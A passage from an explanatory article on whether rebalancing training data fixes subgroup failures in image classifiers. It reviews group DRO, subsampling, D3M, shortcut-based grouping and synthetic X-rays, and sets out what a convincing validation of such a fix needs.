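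Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence that underrepresentation was the cause, because the groups differ in more than their shares. Older patients may have several diseases at once, which could make each one harder to identify. Label quality may also differ between groups. When two radiologists checked 120 images from CheXpert, they agreed with only about half of the labels overall. For pneumothorax, one agreed with 20% of the labels and the other with 40%. If wrong labels are more common in one age group, the model will score worse on that group, however many of its images are in the training data.

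A small group also has few test images. The PadChest test set has about 2,080 images, of which roughly 130 probably come from patients under 40. Only 48 images in the entire dataset show a pneumothorax, so the test set probably has about five, and perhaps none from this age group. A low score for the youngest patients could be partly due to chance.

Experiments that vary a group's share of the training data avoid most of these problems, because every comparison uses the same test patients, with the same diseases and labels. If the model's results on these patients change by more than the noise between training runs, the change in training data is responsible. An experiment that keeps the training set the same size shows whether the mix of groups matters, but it can't separate the benefit of gaining one group's examples from the harm of losing the other's.

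A developer can run a version of this experiment by removing examples instead of collecting more. The two possible learning curves for the night photographs, which level off at 10% and 35% error, give the same error at the current 500 photographs. But if the exponent is 0.5, the first predicts an error of about 52% at 250 photographs and the second about 42%.

The developer could train several models on all the daytime photographs and a different random half of the night ones, then compare their average error at night with that of several models trained on the full set. If the error is about 12 points higher with half the night photographs, a shortage of them is a likely cause of the errors. If it is only 2 points higher, it would make more sense to check the labels, the fence post and the difficulty of the task first.

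## Does rebalancing work, and what counts as proof?

A developer who suspects a shortage of night photographs still has to choose how to rebalance the data, and then show that any improvement came from correcting that shortage. Some fixes add information about foxes and dogs at night, while others only change how much the existing photographs count in training.

| Fix | What it changes | What it can't supply |
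|---|---|---|
| Collect new examples | The amount and the mix of data | Certainty about the cause, because new examples may differ from the old ones in several ways |
| Subsample | Discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest | New information |
| Resample | How often training uses each example | New information |
| Reweight by group | How much each group's errors count | New information |
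| Reweight by loss | How much the model's current mistakes count | A way to tell rare examples from mislabelled ones |
| Retrain the last layer | How the final layer uses existing features | Features that the network never learned |
| Remove harmful examples | Takes out data that hurts the weak group | New information |
| Add synthetic examples | The amount and the mix of data | Details that the generator never learned |

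Subsampling the camera dataset would keep all 500 night photographs and only 500 of the 9,500 daytime ones. Resampling would keep every photograph but show the network each night photograph 19 times as often as each daytime one. Multiplying the loss on night photographs by 19 would have the same effect on average.

Reweighting by loss lets the model's errors set the weights. The best-known version, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the parameters that minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

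$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid g\big].$$

It needs a group label for every training example. Automatic feature reweighting, one of the methods that Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examine, trains without them. It gives each held-out example $i$ a weight

$$\omega_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i},$$

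where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class and $\beta_{y_i}$ adjusts for the size of that class. If $\gamma=4$, a photograph of a fox that the model considers 20% likely to be a fox counts 20 times as much as one it recognises with 95% confidence. A daytime dog that someone labelled "fox" by mistake would get a large weight too.

The method then uses these weights to retrain the last layer. Last-layer retraining freezes the rest of an ordinary network and fits a new final layer to held-out data. When that data has equal numbers from every group, researchers call it deep feature reweighting. Retraining the last layer can stop a classifier from relying on the fence post if the earlier layers also represent the animal, but it can't help if they never learned to represent a fox in the dark.

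### Worst-group accuracy

Most studies of these fixes report worst-group accuracy. They define a group as a combination of a label and an attribute, measure accuracy on each group, and take the lowest:

$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min_{g}\ \mathrm{Acc}(g).$$

In the camera example, the groups are foxes by day, dogs by day, foxes at night and dogs at night. Suppose the model's accuracy on these groups is 92%, 88%, 45% and 75%, respectively. Worst-group accuracy is then 45%, but accuracy across all night photographs is 60% if foxes and dogs are equally common in them.

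The lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on all four groups and the test set has 25 photographs of each, each measurement has a standard error of 8 points, and the lowest of the four will be about 72% on average. Testing the same model on more photographs would usually raise its measured worst-group accuracy without any change to the training data.

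### Simple balancing in 2021 and now

By 2021, researchers had developed several elaborate methods for raising worst-group accuracy. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared two of them with plain balancing on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and trained each combination five times. Just Train Twice, one of the elaborate methods, trains a network briefly and then trains a second one on data that includes many copies of each example the first one got wrong.

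| Method | Needs group labels in training | Average worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 |
| Resampling by class | No | 76.2 |
| Resampling by group | Yes | 78.4 |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes from one dataset, MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. Models can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradiction", but few of the examples contain them. Group DRO scored 78.0% on MultiNLI, and the next best method scored 69.6%. On the other three datasets, subsampling by group averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling used very little data, keeping only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds.

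Resampling is more vulnerable to overfitting than subsampling. A large network can eventually fit every training example, and once the losses are all close to zero, multiplying some of them by 19 changes little. When Idrissi and colleagues removed the safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping training early, resampling by group lost 12 points and subsampling by group lost 1.5.

All of these scores also depend on group labels in the validation data, because the researchers chose each method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on that data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. For ordinary training it fell by 15.6 points, about three times the improvement from subsampling by group.

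More recent work supports the view that balance itself accounts for much of the improvement. Last-layer retraining had seemed to raise worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues' measurements didn't support their initial hypothesis that training clusters each class's activations around the majority's examples and that retraining on unseen data corrects the resulting boundary.

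They then varied the ratio of small groups to large ones from 0.05 to 1, in both the original training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data in each stage fixed. The comparison network trained on both sets at once, so it had just as much data. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. Some earlier gains had come from this difference in balance, which researchers had not accounted for. In Waterbirds, for instance, they had taken the held-out images from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set.

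Equal shares are not always best, however. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Alloula and colleagues cite several other studies in which an equal mix was not the best, and their latent separation hypothesis offers one reason why groups respond differently to rebalancing. Simple balancing is still a strong method when a known shortcut dominates the data and the developer has labels for the relevant groups.

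### D3M

A developer without those labels might look for the individual examples that do the damage. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels*, or D3M, uses training data attribution to find and remove them. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, set out the method, which requires group labels only for a small validation set:

1. Estimate how much each training example $i$ raises or lowers the model's score for the correct answer on each validation example. D3M uses TRAK for this and averages over 100 models. According to the preprint, *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, each model trains on half of the data.
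2. Average these effects within each validation group $g$ to get $\tau(g)_i$.
3. Combine the groups into one score, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss $\ell_g$:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_{g'} e^{\ell_{g'}}}.$$

4. Remove every training example with a negative score and retrain.

Suppose there are only two groups, day with a loss of 0.3 and night with a loss of 1.1. The weights are then 0.31 and 0.69. A daytime photograph of a fox beside the fence post might help on day photographs by 0.04 and hurt on night ones by 0.03. With equal weights its score would be $+0.005$, and D3M would keep it. With the actual weights its score is $0.31\times0.04-0.69\times0.03\approx-0.008$, so D3M removes the photograph.

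Auto-D3M is a version of D3M for developers with no group labels. Each validation example has a list of attribution scores, one per training example. For each class, Auto-D3M stacks these lists into a matrix and finds its first principal component, the direction in which the lists differ most. It then splits the class's validation examples by position along that direction, with 35% on the worse-performing side, and treats the two sides as groups. The assumption is that a weak group depends on different training examples from the rest of its class.

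Jain and colleagues tested both versions on four tasks. One task, CelebA-Age, is to predict age from a set of faces that overrepresents old men and young women. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Group labels | CelebA-Age | CelebA hair colour | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
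| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Resampling by group | All | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Subsampling by group | All | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | All | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

CelebA-Age has about 40,000 images from the large groups and 10,000 from the small ones, so balancing by subsampling means discarding 30,000. D3M needed to remove only about 10,000. (The summary figure of 2.4 times fewer removals implies about 12,500, probably because the rule of removing every negative score goes slightly past the best stopping point.)

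This gain can't come from making the groups equal in size. Even if all 10,000 removed images came from the large groups, the small groups' share would rise only from 20% to 25%. Jain and colleagues also tried removing the same number of images at random, either from the whole dataset or from the large groups alone, and neither helped worst-group accuracy as much as D3M. The comparison with subsampling is less clear, because subsampling leaves 20,000 images while D3M leaves about 40,000. Resampling, which discards nothing, did exactly as well as D3M on this task.

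Part of the improvement in worst-group accuracy may come from removing wrong labels rather than from weakening the link between age and sex. The worst-scoring categories included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, and many of the images in these categories were mislabelled, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey. Removing the five worst categories entirely raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%. Removing or correcting only the mislabelled images would show how much of the improvement comes from fixing the labels.

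As the worst group improved, average accuracy on the other groups also fell. Jain and colleagues report that Auto-D3M raised average accuracy over the four groups in CelebA-Age from 78.0% to 80.1%. If the worst group rose from 56.7% to at least 76.0%, the other three must have lost an average of at least 3.6 points each. The same calculation for resampling by group gives a loss of at least 2.7 points. A developer might accept that trade-off, but couldn't see it from the worst-group accuracy alone.

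The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Ordinary training scored 57.9% on Waterbirds here and 85.5% in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, who used a larger network and tuned it for worst-group accuracy. Against the higher baseline, D3M's 87.2% would look like a small improvement.

Auto-D3M also worked on seven classes of ImageNet, a large image collection without known groups. For example, it separated images of tench (a fish) held by people from images of tench alone, and raised accuracy on the weaker group. Each class has only 50 test images, so if a class splits into two equal groups, a single image changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. On MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues inspected the principal components and chose the one that captured negation, so that result wasn't fully automatic.

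*Text‑Guided Data Attribution* found that shortcuts can distort attribution scores. Its method uses metadata or a vision-language model to produce a written description of the shortcut, then removes only the training images that match the description and have attribution scores that mark them as harmful. This led to higher average and worst-group accuracy than earlier attribution-based removal, but it relies on the description being correct.

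### Choosing the groups to balance

A correct description also matters for ordinary balancing. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built a case modelled on the chest drains that Olesen and colleagues found. In their X-ray version, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and a pacemaker is the shortcut. The pacemaker predicts the label correctly for 95% of the training images from one sex and 80% from the other. A model that relies on it will do better on one sex, although both sexes supply the same number of images. In the test set, the pacemaker does not predict the label.

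They built similar versions of three other datasets and applied four methods for reducing bias, each with many groupings. In total they trained 306 models, using three random seeds per setting. The best groupings raised the AUROC by more than 0.07, and the worst lowered it by up to 0.08. Grouping by sex, or by the equivalent attribute in the other datasets, did harm in 10 of 16 experiments. The table shows accuracy on the two sexes or their equivalents, averaged over resampling and group DRO.

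| Groups used to reduce bias | Accuracy on the worse group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Sex | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| Shortcut and label | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Shortcut, label and sex | 0.792 | 0.020 |

The standard deviations for accuracy are about 0.02, so the improvement from grouping by shortcut and label is clear, but the harm from grouping by sex is within the noise in this table. Grouping by sex did no better than grouping at random, which we should expect because the sexes already had equal shares and resampling by sex left the mix of images unchanged. Resampling by shortcut and label brought the training mix much closer to the test mix. Models tended to perform better when a grouping could bring the two mixes closer, with absolute correlations of 0.73 to 0.97.

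Balancing something other than sex therefore did the most to improve performance on the sex the model handled worse. In the fence post example, the corresponding groups are foxes and dogs with and without the post, whatever the time of day. The group labels don't have to be perfect. Performance began to fall when more than 10% of them were wrong, but even with half wrong, accuracy on the worse group was 0.741, still higher than with ordinary training.

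The researchers had planted a single, known cause, and they did not test groups on which a model does badly because they are rare. If a model fails on night photographs because there are too few of them, grouping by time of day would be right. Alloula and colleagues advise developers who don't know the cause of a gap to consider leaving the data unchanged.

### CompDiff

Rebalancing with synthetic data changes at least three things at once: the mix of groups, the amount of data and the quality of the images. The evidence for CompDiff, an image generator, shows how hard these changes are to separate. CompDiff represents age, sex and race separately, so it can combine them in ways that its training data lacks. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) started from 62,094 chest X-rays in which the rarest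 combinations of the three attributes had only 47 to 92 images.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained disease classifiers on synthetic X-rays and then on real ones. They tested 48 configurations, combining four synthetic datasets, two ways of initialising the classifier and six amounts of real data. CompDiff's images gave a higher AUROC than those of RoentGen-v2, an earlier generator, in 40 of the 48, both on patients from the original source and on those from a separate dataset, CheXpert.

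This result concerns image quality. In each configuration, the two generators supplied datasets of almost the same size with the same intended mix of patients, so balance could not have caused the difference between them. Only one of the four synthetic datasets was demographically balanced, and it was also by far the largest:

| Synthetic dataset | Mix of patients | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | Natural | 62,094 |
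| 2× | Natural | 124,188 |
| 3× | Natural | 186,282 |
| Balanced | Roughly equal groups | About 415,000 |

If the balanced dataset produced better classifiers than the others, the extra 229,000 images could be the reason. To isolate the effect of balance, the researchers could train classifiers on 186,282 images drawn from the balanced dataset and compare them with classifiers trained on the 3× dataset from the same generator. To isolate the effect of dataset size, they could compare the classifiers trained on that sample with ones trained on the full balanced dataset.

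The 48 configurations also share training images and test patients, so they are not 48 independent confirmations. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated some of the training with four runs per generator and dataset. These are CompDiff's average advantages in AUROC over RoentGen-v2, with 95% intervals:

| Training data | Original source | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.0113 (0.0067 to 0.0158) | 0.0088 (0.0039 to 0.0137) |
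| Synthetic, then all real images | 0.0013 (−0.0026 to 0.0053) | 0.0029 (−0.0007 to 0.0066) |
| Synthetic and real mixed | 0.0010 (−0.0006 to 0.0026) | −0.0061 (−0.0096 to −0.0025) |

The advantage was clear only for classifiers that never trained on real X-rays. A hospital that already has 62,000 real images would gain little or nothing from choosing the better generator, at least in average performance.

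The researchers took the sex, race or age group that scored lowest with RoentGen-v2 in each configuration and checked whether it scored higher with CompDiff. It did in 69% to 90% of configurations, depending on the attribute and the test set. But a group can score lowest partly by bad luck in one training run, and would then tend to score higher with another classifier that was no better. Some scores also rest on very few patients. In the original source's test set, only two Hispanic patients had the rarest of the eight diagnoses. Ibrahim and colleagues say their counts don't establish that gaps between groups narrowed.

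### What a convincing validation needs

Each weakness in these studies has a practical remedy. A developer who wants to show that more night photographs fixed a classifier needs seven things:

| Requirement | Error it rules out |
|---|---|
| Several training runs with different seeds, before and after the change | A lucky run looks like an improvement |
| A size-matched control | Any equally large change to the data would have helped as much |
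| Fresh test data from the group | The group looked bad by chance at first and would have scored higher anyway |
| Results for all other groups | The fix moved the errors elsewhere |
| A check on the best group | The gap narrowed because the best group got worse |
| A test of the rival cause | The fix worked for a different reason |
| Test groups that played no part in tuning | The developer chose settings that suit only the groups in the validation data |

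The size-matched control depends on the fix. If the fix adds 2,000 night photographs, the control adds 2,000 daytime photographs, and if the fix removes 10,000 images, the control removes 10,000 at random. All versions should also train for the same number of steps, because a larger dataset usually means more training.

The accuracy gap between two groups can shrink without either group improving. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% in the daytime and stays at 60% at night, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. Reporting both accuracies, rather than only the gap, shows the daytime drop. Worst-group accuracy can also mislead when reported alone, because it can rise while every other group gets worse.

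The last requirement follows from the tuning effect that Idrissi and colleagues measured. If the developer tries 50 recipes and keeps the one with the best accuracy on night validation photographs, part of its lead will be due to chance. Testing the recipe on new night photographs from the same cameras would correct for this. Testing it on photographs from cameras and conditions that the developer never examined, such as fog or snow, would also show whether it helps beyond the groups it was tuned for.

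### A fix that works for the wrong reason

Suppose the developer believes that 500 night photographs are too few. The team collects 2,000 more and hires wildlife specialists to label them. Accuracy on fresh night photographs, whose labels the specialists have checked, rises from 60% to 76%. Daytime accuracy stays at 90%. Adding 2,000 daytime photographs instead raises nighttime accuracy by only one point. The developer concludes that night photographs were underrepresented.

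But the new photographs also had different labellers from the old ones. To test whether the labelling explains the result instead, the developer trains the classifier on two more versions of the data. In one, the original annotators label the 2,000 new photographs. In the other, the specialists relabel the original 500 and the developer adds no new photographs.

| Training data | Accuracy at night (%) |
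|---|---|
| Original | 60 |
| Original plus 2,000 daytime photographs | 61 |
| Original plus 2,000 night photographs, specialists' labels | 76 |
| Original plus 2,000 night photographs, original annotators' labels | 62 |
| Original with its 500 night photographs relabelled | 74 |

If each figure is the average of five runs and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between any two figures has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Relabelling 500 photographs therefore explains most of the improvement, and adding 2,000 photographs labelled the old way may have had no effect. The original annotators had probably labelled dark foxes as dogs.

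The first experiment had several runs, a size-matched control, fresh test data and results for the other groups, but its conclusion was wrong. The mistake matters even though the classifier improved, because relabelling 500 photographs would have been much cheaper than collecting 2,000. The developer will probably waste money if it next orders 5,000 night photographs and has the original annotators label them.

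### How the studies score

The five main studies of rebalancing meet these requirements to very different degrees:

| Requirement | Idrissi and colleagues | Hill and colleagues | Jain and colleagues | Alloula and colleagues (*Subgroups Matter*) | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several runs | Yes, 5 | Yes, 3 | Partly | Yes, 3 | Partly, 4 in the repeats |
| Size-matched control | No | Yes | Yes, on one dataset | Yes, random groups | Not for balance |
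| Fresh test data | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| All other groups | No | No | Average only | Yes | Yes |
| Check on the best group | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Rival cause | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Groups not used for tuning | No | No | Auto-D3M only | Partly | Partly |

"Partly" for fresh test data means the study used the held-out part of an existing dataset. This is less of a problem here than in slice discovery, because most of these researchers fixed their groups in advance instead of searching for errors. Jain and colleagues give no measure of variation in their main comparison, so differences of a point or two between methods there may be noise.

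*Subgroups Matter* provides the strongest evidence, largely because its researchers planted the cause. Both groups also gained accuracy with the best grouping. The better group's accuracy, calculated by adding the gap between the groups to the worse group's accuracy, rose from about 0.77 with ordinary training to 0.81. Among studies where nobody planted the cause, Hill and colleagues provide the best test of a rival cause, but their main results cover only the worst group.

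When developers blame a training data gap, the remedy they usually have in mind is collecting new real examples from the failing group, but none of the five studies did this. Testing that remedy properly need not be expensive. The worked example would take 25 training runs, five on each of the five versions of the camera dataset, and for a small image classifier these would probably cost less than the photographs.
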